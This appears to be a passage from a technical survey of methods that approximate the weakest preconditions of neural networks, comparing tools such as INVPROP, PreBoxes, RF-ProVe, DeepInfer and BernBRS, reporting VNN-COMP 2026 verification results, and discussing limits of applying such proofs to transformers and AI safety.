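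Björklund and colleagues ran both methods on a network that has two hidden neurons and predicts whether a person has a high income. They weighted the inputs by a model of the population and asked what share of women and what share of men the network classifies as high-income. PREMAP2 split on both neurons, so its set was exact and it used samples only to estimate the volume.

| Group | PREMAP2, average estimate | Boetius and colleagues, proved limits |
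|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.584 | 0.564 to 0.574 |
| Men | 0.695 | 0.678 to 0.688 |

Both estimates are above the proved upper limits. This is largely due to the weights, which reduced the effective sample size for men to about 7 per cent of the actual number of samples.

On a larger network with 15 hidden neurons, Björklund and colleagues conclude that the gap between men and women always exceeds a fairness threshold of 0.15. They compare the outer approximation for women, which averages 0.532, with the inner approximation for men, which averages 0.669. But these averages differ by 0.137, which is below the threshold.

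## Other ways to approximate a precondition

PREMAP approximates a precondition with polytopes and proves that the approximation either lies inside the exact set (an inner approximation) or contains it (an outer approximation). INVPROP specialises in outer approximations. Symbolic interpolation produces both kinds, and PreBoxes produces inner approximations made only of boxes. RF-ProVe gains speed by allowing a small share of inputs from outside the exact set. DeepInfer infers a condition on the inputs but proves nothing about it.

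### Half-spaces around the precondition

To enclose a weakest precondition, we can choose a direction c in the input space and find the smallest value m of the weighted sum c·x over all inputs in the precondition. The half-space c·x ≥ m then contains the whole precondition. The half-spaces for several directions intersect in a polytope, which is an outer approximation. If we replace m with a smaller number, the half-space is looser but still contains the precondition.

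Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, present INVPROP, which computes a lower limit on m. They start from the exact problem, "minimise c·x over all x in X with f(x) in Y", and simplify it in three steps:

1. Write the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which every constraint is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that is 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU is off or on. The solution is exactly m, but finding it can take exponential time.
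2. Replace each ReLU by the triangle that encloses its graph. This removes the whole-number variables and leaves a linear program. It also admits some combinations of values that the network never produces, so the minimum can only fall, and the result is a valid lower limit on m. Solving such a program for every neuron would still take too long.
3. Replace the linear program by its dual, which has a multiplier for each constraint. Every permitted choice of multipliers gives a lower limit on the program's minimum, and the best choice equals it. INVPROP computes the limit from the multipliers by a formula and improves them by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. It needs no linear-programming solver, and it can stop at any time with a valid answer.

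A small network from the paper shows how the multipliers work:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1), with x between −2 and 2 and the postcondition 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02.

If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs less than 1, so y is too small. Otherwise y = 2x + 1, so the exact precondition is 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.01.

To bound x from below, take any multiplier γ ≥ 0. Every input with y ≥ 1 makes γ(1 − y) zero or negative, so x ≥ x + γ(1 − y). The two neurons' sums range from −2 to 2 and from −1 to 3, and their upper lines add up to y ≤ 1.25(x + 2). Hence

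x ≥ x + γ(1 − 1.25(x + 2)) = (1 − 1.25γ)x − 1.5γ.

With γ = 0, this gives only the domain's own lower bound, x ≥ −2. With γ = 0.8, x cancels on the right and the lower bound rises to −1.2. With γ = 1, the right-hand side is smallest at x = 2, and the lower bound falls back to −2. All three bounds are valid, and 0.8 is the best choice of γ. PREMAP's multiplier β works the same way, but it enforces the sign of a split neuron instead of a condition on the output.

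### Why all layers need repeated tightening

An ordinary verifier computes each neuron's bounds once, from the first layer to the last, because they depend only on earlier layers. When the output must satisfy a condition, that condition also restricts the neurons before it. Tightening any neuron's bounds then improves the relaxation of the whole network, which can tighten the bounds on all the others.

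In the example, the lower lines of slope 1 give y ≥ 2x + 1, so y ≤ 1.02 implies x ≤ 0.01. After one round, x lies between −1.2 and 0.01. These limits lower the neurons' upper lines, and a second round raises the lower limit on x to −0.014. The second neuron is now always on and needs no relaxation, and a third round raises the limit to −0.004. With further rounds, the limit approaches its exact value of 0. Kotha and colleagues point out that constraints before the first neuron alone leave its sum between −2 and 2, while constraints after it alone only limit the sum to at most 1.02.

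INVPROP repeats this process for every layer, from the last to the first, until the limits on the input stop improving. In one control problem, the repetition reduced the width of a layer's intervals by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the final approximation by four orders of magnitude. The limits on the neurons do not depend on the direction c, so all the half-spaces can share them. However, the work grows quadratically with the network's depth, while the work for ordinary bound propagation grows linearly.

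### Results for INVPROP

The first control test uses a double integrator, an object described by its position and velocity. A network sets its acceleration. The task is to enclose the states from which the object enters an obstacle region within ten steps. The network and the equations of motion for one step are combined into a single network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, and chaining ten copies gives 21 layers.

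Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBreach-LP, the best available method for the problem. INVPROP's approximation had 1.46 times the volume of the exact set and took 17.9 seconds to compute. ReBreach-LP's had 4,021 times the volume of the exact set and took 42.9 seconds, even though it split the input region. ReBreach-LP does not use the output condition to tighten the limits on the neurons, and its bounds grow looser with every step back in time. The volumes are estimates from a million samples, but the approximations are proved to contain the exact set.

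The second test is a quadrotor with six state variables and a network with layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 neurons. The paper reports an approximation 257 times smaller than ReBreach-LP's, computed 3.29 times faster. These figures don't quite match its table of results, which lists volumes of 0.064 for ReBreach-LP and 0.0000249 for the paper's method. That is a ratio of about 2,570, so the second number may have one zero too many. The listed times, 662 and 214 seconds, give a ratio of 3.1. ReBreach-LP used 15,625 partitions to reach a volume of 0.064. Without them it took only 12 seconds, but the volume was 64.

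A single polytope fits poorly if the precondition is not convex. Kotha and colleagues enclosed the inputs that a classifier with layers of 200, 200, 3 and 2 neurons accepts as normal:

| Method | Volume relative to exact set | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program, one polytope | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| INVPROP, one polytope | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP, domain cut into four | 1.14 | 12 |

Splitting the domain gave a better result than solving the problem exactly for one polytope, because a convex set that contains a nonconvex precondition must also contain points outside the precondition.

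This classifier is the largest network for which the paper computes a preimage. The abstract also mentions an object detector with 167,000 neurons, but the task there was to verify robustness. Using the output condition "the answer is wrong" helped the verifier α,β-CROWN prove 54 of 116 difficult cases, up from 48.

### Simplifying the set at every layer

*Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) works backwards through the layers like the exact method, but uses interpolants, a concept from logic, to simplify the set at each layer before moving on. If conditions A and B can never hold together, an interpolant is a condition that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only variables that occur in both. In terms of sets, it contains all of A and no part of B. There are usually many interpolants, so the algorithm can look for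 a simple one.

Here A describes the inputs to a layer that lead into the set already computed for the next layer. B is a finite list of the values that reach this layer from sampled inputs with bad outputs. The interpolant then contains every value that can lead to a good output and excludes every value in B.

For the earlier example f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1) with the postcondition y ≥ 2, the exact set is −5 to −3 together with 3 to 5. If the sampled bad inputs are −2, 0 and 2, one possible interpolant is "x ≤ −2.5 or x ≥ 2.5". It still admits the bad input 2.7 because no sample excluded it. A solver checks that the interpolant contains A, and the algorithm corrects the interpolant if the solver finds a counterexample. This check proves the outer approximation, even though the algorithm uses samples to find it. Applying the procedure to the bad outputs and taking the complement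 gives an inner approximation.

Dathathri and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to name the quadrant of a point in the plane. For the answer "third quadrant", they obtained an outer approximation of five polytopes and an inner one of two. Both approximations showed that the network misclassifies points near the border with the fourth quadrant. For a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, they used the two approximations to check robustness at 50 points. This settled 49 points in 1.4 seconds, and the last fell in the gap between the approximations.

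The sets can be very simple. For a cart-pole controller with two hidden layers, the outer approximation for each of the two actions was a union of two half-spaces and took less than five minutes to compute. The complement of each union was a single polytope inside the set for the other action. A controller that used one of these sets in place of the network also achieved a perfect score.

The method scales poorly to wide layers. In Dathathri and colleagues' tests, running time grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with their width, and the largest network had four hidden layers of 20 neurons. The solver has to prove containment across a whole layer at once, and each additional neuron doubles the number of on/off patterns.

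### PreBoxes: guess, then prove

A box is a polytope that limits each input separately, such as "distance between 10,000 and 20,000 feet and speed between 600 and 700 feet per second". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks*, build inner approximations from boxes alone. Their tool, PreBoxes, guesses where the good boxes are and then asks a verifier to prove them:

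1. Add layers to the end of the network so that it has one output, which is positive exactly when the input satisfies the postcondition. Maximum units can express both "and" and "or", so the postcondition may combine inequalities in either way.
2. Cut the domain into a grid of small boxes.
3. Run the network on sample points along the boundary of each small box, and discard the box if any point is bad.
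4. Merge neighbouring boxes that remain into larger ones.
5. Send the merged boxes to α,β-CROWN, starting with those that contain the most small boxes, and keep the ones it proves.
6. Sample the boxes that failed. If they seem to contain enough good inputs, split them and start again.

Step 3 can miss a group of bad inputs in the middle of a box, but step 5 detects such mistakes. Poor guesses therefore slow the method and reduce its coverage, but they never cause the precondition to include a bad input.

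A box bounds each input variable separately, so a person can read it as a specification and compare it directly with an engineering requirement. A program can check whether a point lies inside the box with two comparisons per variable. One side of a general polytope may instead bound a weighted sum of distance, angle and speed, which has no obvious physical meaning.

Boxes lose volume because they fit slanted boundaries badly. In the two-neuron network, the exact precondition of y ≤ 0.5 was a hexagon of area 11/16, which a single polytope describes exactly. The largest box inside it is the left half of the square, which covers 73 per cent of the hexagon. A second box raises the coverage to 91 per cent and leaves two triangles. The largest box in each triangle fills half of it and leaves two smaller triangles, so four boxes cover 95 per cent and eight cover 98. Each further halving of the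 uncovered area takes twice as many new boxes as the one before.

A single box misses a larger share of the good inputs as the number of input dimensions grows. Suppose the good inputs fill a corner that one slanted inequality cuts off a d-dimensional box. A single box can fill at most d!/dᵈ of that corner's volume, which is 50 per cent in two dimensions but only 3.8 per cent in five.

The measured results depend mostly on the size of the domain. Liu and colleagues compared PreBoxes with the 2023 version of PREMAP on eight ACAS Xu problems, with ten minutes for each. On three problems, PREMAP's polytopes covered 50 to 63 per cent of the exact set, while PreBoxes' boxes covered 28 to 34 per cent. On the other five, PREMAP found nothing, and the boxes covered between 5 and 33 per cent.

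Cartpole gave a similar result. On a small domain, PreBoxes covered 60 and 34 per cent for the two actions, and the polytopes covered 75 per cent in the same time. On a domain about 400,000 times larger, the boxes covered about 80 per cent within 21 seconds, while the polytope method had still produced nothing after more than half an hour. Linear bounds are loose over such a large region, and PreBoxes avoids this problem by applying them only to boxes that already look promising.

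PreBoxes also worked on the ACAS Xu domain with all five inputs varying. After an hour per problem, its coverage ranged from 0.8 to 47 per cent. When the advisory had to be "clear of conflict" or "weak left", coverage was 38 per cent on one network and 6 per cent on another.

The largest networks in the study have 1,024 to 2,048 neurons, including some sigmoid neurons, and estimate the number of records a database query will return. When the number of free inputs to one of these networks rose from four to six, coverage fell from 70 to 55 per cent and the time rose from 151 to 1,776 seconds. The initial grid has five divisions per input, so each additional input multiplies the number of small boxes by five.

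### RF-ProVe: boxes with a statistical guarantee

The verifier accounts for much of PreBoxes' running time. RF-ProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, replaces it with random tests. The tool labels 20,000 random inputs as good or bad and uses them to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random selection of the samples. Each tree divides the domain into boxes by repeatedly splitting it at some value of one input variable. RF-ProVe collects the boxes that contain only good samples, draws new samples in any box that has too few, and discards the boxes in which it finds a bad input.

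The number of samples follows from a theorem about purity, the share of a box's volume that consists of good inputs. Let R and δ be numbers between 0 and 1, and draw n independent, uniformly distributed inputs from the box, where

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

If all n samples are good, the purity of the box is at least R with confidence at least 1 − δ, because a box with purity below R passes all n tests with probability below Rⁿ, which is at most δ. Marzari and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which requires 1,379 samples per box, however many inputs the network has.

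A second theorem concerns coverage. Let N be the number of inputs, D the depth of the trees and ξ = 2⁻ᴰ the smallest width they can resolve when each input runs from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes that the exact precondition W is a union of disjoint boxes whose sides are all at least kξ long, for some k ≥ 3, and that there are more than n/ξᴺ training samples. Then, with high probability, the union A of the boxes found satisfies

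vol(A ∩ W) ≥ ((k − 2)/k)ᴺ · vol(W) and vol(A ∩ W) ≥ R · vol(A).

The experiments do not meet these assumptions. The precondition of a ReLU network usually has slanted sides, so it is not a finite union of boxes. The trees have depth 5, so even with four inputs the theorem requires over 1.4 billion training samples, while the experiments use 20,000. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the coverage figures below, which, like PREMAP's, are estimates from 10,000 random inputs.

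| Task | Boxes | Coverage | Bad inputs | Time (s) | PREMAP's time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 | 12.8 |
| Cartpole | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 | 32 |
| Lunarlander | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 | 85 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 | 656 |

PREMAP missed the 90 per cent target on Dubinsrejoin. ε-ProVe, an earlier statistical method that uses only one decision tree, produced 4,929 boxes there and reached 85 per cent before it ran into memory problems. RF-ProVe needs its additional tests, because without them the share of bad inputs rose to about 3.5 per cent on Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin.

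The purity guarantee is also weaker for the whole answer than for one box, because the 99.9 per cent confidence applies to each box separately. Among a thousand slightly impure candidates, one may well pass. Taking about 2,760 samples per box would fix this by giving the same confidence for 1,024 boxes together.

Overlapping boxes are another problem, because the proof adds up their volumes as if they were disjoint. Suppose two boxes of volume 1 share 0.9 of their volume, and each has 0.5 per cent bad inputs, all outside the shared part. The union has a volume of 1.1 and contains 0.9 per cent bad inputs, which exceeds the limit.

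RF-ProVe accepts a box without new tests if the box already contains n good training samples. The tree selected the box because those samples were good, so they are not an independent test of it.

### What a small error rate can hide

At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the bad inputs may all lie together, because the theorem does not restrict where they are. In many dimensions, a region with a small share of the volume can still be wide. In a box with five inputs, a region with 0.5 per cent of the volume can be 35 per cent as wide as the box in every direction. With eight inputs, as in Dubinsrejoin, it can be 52 per cent as wide.

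Sampling often misses small regions of bad inputs. If 0.1 per cent of a box is bad, 1,379 random samples miss all of the bad inputs about one time in four. If the network has five inputs, a bad region of that size can still be a quarter as wide as the box in every direction.

The rate also depends on inputs being uniformly distributed over the box. A controller may steer the system into the bad pocket and keep it there for many steps, and an attacker can search for the pocket. Either way, the share of wrong outputs in use can be far above 0.5 per cent. A proved inner approximation has no such pockets, so its guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs.

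### Proved limits on a probability

Some applications require only a low probability of failure. For these, Boetius and colleagues compute proven lower and upper limits on the probability that an input is good, without relying on statistical confidence levels. Their algorithm keeps a list of boxes, starting with the whole domain. In each round, it selects the boxes with the highest probability and computes linear bounds on the network's output for each. If the bounds prove that every input in a box is good, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower limit. If they prove that every input is bad, it subtracts the probability from the upper limit, which starts at 1. It splits the boxes that the bounds don't settle and continues.

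The true probability of a good output always lies between the two limits. The limits converge under suitable splitting rules if the boundary between good and bad outputs has probability zero. The boxes proved good form an inner approximation of the precondition, and removing the boxes proved bad from the domain leaves an outer approximation. In an earlier case study of robustness for ACAS Xu, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, another method with proved limits. It also compared favourably with ε-ProVe, although ε-ProVe provides only a confidence interval.

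The limits apply to the probability distribution that the user supplies. If this distribution is a poor description of an aircraft's real encounters, the proof is still correct, but the limits may not hold for those encounters.

### DeepInfer: rules without a guarantee

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) uses the language of weakest preconditions to predict whether a classifier's answer for a new input is correct. Its tool, DeepInfer, starts from the postcondition that the output is at least 0.95 and works backwards through the layers to a separate limit for each input feature.

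The obstacle is that a layer with, say, 12 inputs and 8 outputs has no inverse. The exact rule for affine layers never needs one, since it substitutes the layer's formula into the inequality. The result, however, is an inequality that mixes all the inputs. To get a separate limit for each input, DeepInfer treats the limits on the outputs as if they were values and solves for the inputs by least squares. It multiplies the output limits by the matrix

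γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ,

which turns a list with one entry per output into a list with one entry per input. The formula works only for layers with at least as many outputs as inputs, because otherwise WᵀW has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution closest to zero from the infinitely many that exist.

The rule can fail even for a layer with two inputs and one output. Let y = x₁ − x₂, with the postcondition y ≥ 1. The solution of x₁ − x₂ = 1 closest to the origin is (0.5, −0.5), so the rule gives the precondition x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ −0.5. The input (1, 1) satisfies this condition, but the output is 0, so the condition is not sound. The input (0, −2) violates it, although the output is 2, so the condition also excludes good inputs. It is therefore neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the weakest precondition, which is the half-plane x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.

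The step from equations to inequalities causes the error. A negative weight reverses the direction of an inequality, and a limit on a sum does not imply a limit on each term. Even a sound rule would not guarantee correct predictions here, because a classifier can be confident, with an output of at least 0.95, and still be wrong.

The inferred limits could still be useful as a warning signal. DeepInfer counts how often each feature violates its limit on a validation set and uses the average count as a threshold. For new data, it compares each feature's count with the threshold and labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 small classifiers for four tasks, such as predicting diabetes or credit risk. For the more accurate models, they report that DeepInfer labelled 98 per cent of the correct predictions as correct (a recall of 0.98). Its F-1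 score, which combines recall with the share of predictions labelled correct that were in fact correct, was 0.84. An earlier tool, SelfChecker, had a recall of 0.59 and an F-1 score of 0.52.

Despite these scores, DeepInfer seldom detects a mistake. For one diabetes model, 119 of 153 predictions were correct. DeepInfer trusted 118 of these, but also 33 of the 34 wrong ones. Its F-1 score was 0.87, the same as if it had trusted every prediction. For 24 of the 29 models, DeepInfer trusted more than 80 per cent of the wrong predictions.

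Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violated limits and the number of wrong predictions. Both counts tend to grow with the size of the test set, which ranges from 153 to 2,116 cases, so size may account for much of the correlation. The published tables are also inconsistent in places. For another diabetes model, DeepInfer marks 37 predictions as trusted in one table and all 153 in another.

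### Guarantees and network sizes

The last column of the table lists the largest network on which each method approximated a precondition or, for the last two methods, which have different goals, the largest network on which they performed their own tasks.

| Method | Direction | Guarantee | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVPROP | Outer | Proved | Layers of 200, 200, 3 and 2 neurons |
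| Symbolic interpolation | Outer and inner | Proved | Four hidden layers of 20 neurons |
| PreBoxes | Inner | Proved | Up to 2,048 neurons, six free inputs |
| RF-ProVe | Roughly inner, with some bad inputs | Purity of at least 99.5% per box, with 99.9% confidence | Two hidden layers of 256 neurons, eight inputs |
| Boetius and colleagues | Lower and upper limits on a probability | Proved | At least 300 hidden neurons, five inputs (ACAS Xu) |
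| DeepInfer | Neither | None | 2,949 weights and biases, 22 inputs |

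## Which networks the methods can handle

Verifiers can check a small input region on networks that are far too large for researchers to describe the whole precondition. On the ACAS Xu networks, for example, three tools settled all 186 problems in the 2026 VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. But PreBoxes covered less than half of the exact precondition in each of its hour-long runs on these networks.

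### Why a whole precondition is harder

Most neurons are stable on a small region and need no relaxation, but far more are unstable on a large domain, and each unstable neuron adds error to the bounds.

A check can also tolerate some error. If the correct class leads by at least 2 points everywhere in a region, bounds that are off by 1.9 points still prove that the network picks that class. A description of the precondition has to locate its boundary, where the lead is 0 and any error reduces the volume described. A check can also stop at the first bad input, while a description must still separate that input from the good ones around it.

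The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases) and 150,528 inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Each property concerned small changes to one image, affecting a single pixel in some cases and every pixel in others. By comparison, the patches in Björklund and colleagues' tests of PREMAP2 left at most 108 inputs free to vary.

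### VNN-COMP 2026

Each competition problem consists of a network, an input region, a condition on the output and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. The teams vote on which sets of problems enter the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 16 sets in the main track and puts VGG-16 and the transformers in a secondary track. In 2026 the main track grew to 24 sets, including VGG-16 and the transformers, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks.

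α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026 and solved 3,164 problems, or 93.8 per cent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of all problems came from one set of small text classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 90.9 per cent of the rest. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that looks for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46 per cent.

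The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Free inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
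| Binary traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The smallest image classifiers in the table, the transformers, have the most unsolved problems, so parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers and the transformers, they removed problems that could be proved with simple linear bounds. They drew another set from 60,000 robustness problems on six image classifiers. α,β-CROWN had settled all but 5 per cent of these, with 1,000 seconds for each. The designers picked 60 of the 60,000, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle, and it solved 38 of the 60 in the competition.

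### Curved activation functions

The exact methods rely on each neuron being linear on either side of 0. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is curved. If a network computes σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) and the postcondition is that the output be at least 1.5, the boundary of the precondition is a curve through (1.10, 1.10) and (2.20, 0.41). As x₁ grows, the curve approaches the line x₂ = 0 but never reaches it. No finite union of polytopes has this boundary, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes the set exactly.

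GELU, a common activation function in language models, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is also curved, and it falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75 before rising. The condition "output at least −0.1" holds for z below about −1.5 and for z above about −0.25, so even one neuron can split the precondition into two separate regions.

Linear relaxation still works for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, because two straight lines can enclose the curve over a bounded interval. The resulting network bounds give inner and outer approximations in the same way as for ReLU. A finite number of splits makes the bounds exact for a ReLU network, but splitting a sigmoid only reduces the error. The approximations can keep getting closer to the exact set, but they generally never reach it.

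This matters less for checking a region, where the bounds need not be exact. The power-grid predictors contain sigmoids, sines, cosines and squares, and α,β-CROWN still settled 68 of their 69 problems.

Piecewise-linear networks can also be hard to verify. The binary traffic-sign classifiers use a function that jumps from −1 to 1, so their exact preconditions are still made up of polytopes, some without their boundaries. No tool proved any property of these networks. Many of the properties were false, but nine remain undecided.

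### BernBRS: an architecture chosen for analysis

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, work with networks whose activation functions make backward analysis easier. Each neuron applies a Bernstein polynomial, which for an interval from l to u has the form

q(z) = Σ cᵢ · C(n, i)(z − l)ⁱ(u − z)ⁿ⁻ⁱ/(u − l)ⁿ, summed over i = 0, …, n.

The factors that multiply the coefficients cᵢ are never negative on the interval and add up to 1, so q(z) is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest. These two coefficients therefore bound the neuron without a search for the curve's highest and lowest points.

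For example, z² on the interval from −1 to 1 has the coefficients 1, −1 and 1, which bound it between −1 and 1, although its true range is 0 to 1. On the half from 0 to 1, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, which give the exact range. The coefficients also give parallel lines above and below the curve. These lines are −1 and 1 on the full interval, a gap of 2, and z − 0.5 and z on the half, a gap of 0.5. Halving an interval generally divides the gap by about four.

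BernBRS computes an inner and an outer approximation in the same run. It keeps a list of pieces, each with a range for every input and every neuron's sum, and processes each piece as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds on the output.
2. Work backwards from the postcondition to narrow the ranges, then recompute the bounds. Repeat this a few times.
3. If the bounds prove every input in the piece good, add the piece to both approximations. If they prove every input bad, discard it.
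4. Otherwise, split the piece. When the budget runs out, use the bounds to find an inner and an outer part of each remaining piece.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output is a sum with one term per neuron. The tool estimates how much each possible split would reduce this sum to decide whether to split an input or neurons. It can also restrict many neurons at once to the narrow ranges that contain nearly all sampled values. Separate pieces cover the inputs that produce values outside these ranges, so no input is lost. Restricting p neurons this way creates at most 2p + 1 pieces, whereas dividing each neuron's range into three would create 3ᵖ.

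Albool and Shoukry tested the tool on fully connected image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, allowing every pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range or by 0.02. They set each postcondition so that about half of the inputs satisfied it. For small digit classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons, the inner approximations covered about 84 per cent of the exact set. For the largest traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 networks, they covered an average of 37 and 48 per cent in one group of networks, but 6 and 2 per cent in the other. The outer approximations for these large networks filled roughly 73 to 98 per cent of the domain, while the exact set would fill about 50.

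A baseline that used linear bounds and split only the inputs had a coverage of 0 in all 108 runs. The experiments do not include PREMAP or INVPROP, which handle only ReLU networks, so they do not show whether a Bernstein network is easier to analyse than a ReLU network of equal accuracy. Anyone who already has a ReLU network would also have to train a Bernstein network to replace it, and a precondition of the replacement guarantees nothing about the original.

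### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain an operation called attention, which combines information from different words or image patches. It computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q, K and V are tables of numbers that all depend on the input, and d is a constant. A ReLU network multiplies its values only by constant weights. Attention multiplies one varying quantity by another, and the softmax adds exponentials and a division.

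Suppose two numbers q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Their product satisfies two linear upper bounds:

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

At q = 0.5 and k = −0.5, the product is −0.25, while the first bound gives 2 and the second gives 0. At q = −0.5 and k = 0.5, the second bound is the loose one. Using the smaller bound at every point would be best, but the resulting function is not linear.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) solve this problem with a ReLU. The smaller of two numbers a and b is a − max(0, a − b). Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(a − b) gives the linear bound (1 − α)a + αb, a blend of the two original bounds. An optimiser can tune α as it does for an ordinary ReLU network.

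This method, BuFFeT, was tested on ten transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. One was TinyBERT, a compact language model whose smaller standard version has 14.5 million parameters. Each task was to prove that the judgement stays the same when the numbers representing chosen words change by a limited amount. BuFFeT was more precise than the best earlier method on most of the 1,400 tasks.

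The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are much smaller, with two or three layers, and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For 123 of 200 images, α,β-CROWN proved that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 leaves the answer unchanged. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose wrong proofs. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks and only one of α,β-CROWN's, so 123 is the safer figure. The competition's image generators include larger transformers, but Ladner and colleagues give only results that combine these with convolutional networks.

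*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such checks to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, sampling still exposed wrong certificates. With a factor of 2, sampling found none in the 450 test cases, but the share of certified cases fell from 54 to 40 per cent at one size of change. Since only sampling supports the choice of factor, these certificates look more like strong evidence than proofs.

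Albool and Shoukry replaced the last block and the classifier of a TinyBERT model with a Bernstein network trained to imitate them. The two agreed on 99.2 per cent of test sentences. In each of 43 sentences, the researchers let one word vary within a box in the 312-dimensional space of word representations. These boxes contained 6,321 actual words, counted once per box, and BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them leave the imitation's answer unchanged. TinyBERT itself kept its answer for all 6,321, but the researchers showed this by running it on each word, which requires no proof about a box.

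### Three obstacles for language models

Size is the most obvious obstacle. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2. The number of possible inputs grows even faster. One can test every replacement for a single word, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens. The network also has to run once for each token of a reply, with that token added to the next input, so a guarantee for one token covers only the first step. If the model picks tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to both good and bad replies. Then the rule that the bad inputs are exactly those outside the weakest precondition fails, as it did for Dijkstra's coin-tossing program, unless the random numbers count as part of the input.

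The non-linear layers are a separate obstacle, even in small models such as the vision transformers. Better bounds or a different architecture can reduce the difficulty.

A weakest precondition requires a postcondition, the set Y of acceptable outputs, and nobody can write "this reply contains no harmful advice" as inequalities on token scores. Faster computers and better bounds would not solve this problem. One could train a second network to score replies for harm and require a low score, but the precondition would then guarantee only a low score, and any harmful reply that the second network scored low would count as acceptable. The same problem can arise for inputs, since no formula defines which camera images show a runway.

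The safeNLP text classifiers in VNN-COMP are an example of what researchers can specify instead. One classifier recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the result. To build a specification, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways without changing its meaning and drew the smallest box around all the versions. The network must put every point in this box in the same class as the original sentence.

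The classifiers satisfied 418 of the 1,080 specifications and violated the other 662. A violation may occur at a point that corresponds to no real sentence, and the box may not contain a paraphrase that nobody thought of. Even satisfying every specification would cover only how the system sorts questions. The designers suggest using such verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, but the larger system's replies would still have no guarantee.

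### Proofs as a basis for AI safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proofs to establish that advanced AI is safe. Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm. The main argument for this approach is that tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, which is a weak basis for trusting a system that could cause a catastrophe.

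A network's weakest precondition could supply one step of such a proof. If the world model implies that every action in a set Y is acceptable, then the network f chooses an acceptable action in every situation in wp(f, Y). Computing the precondition does not establish that Y is the right set.

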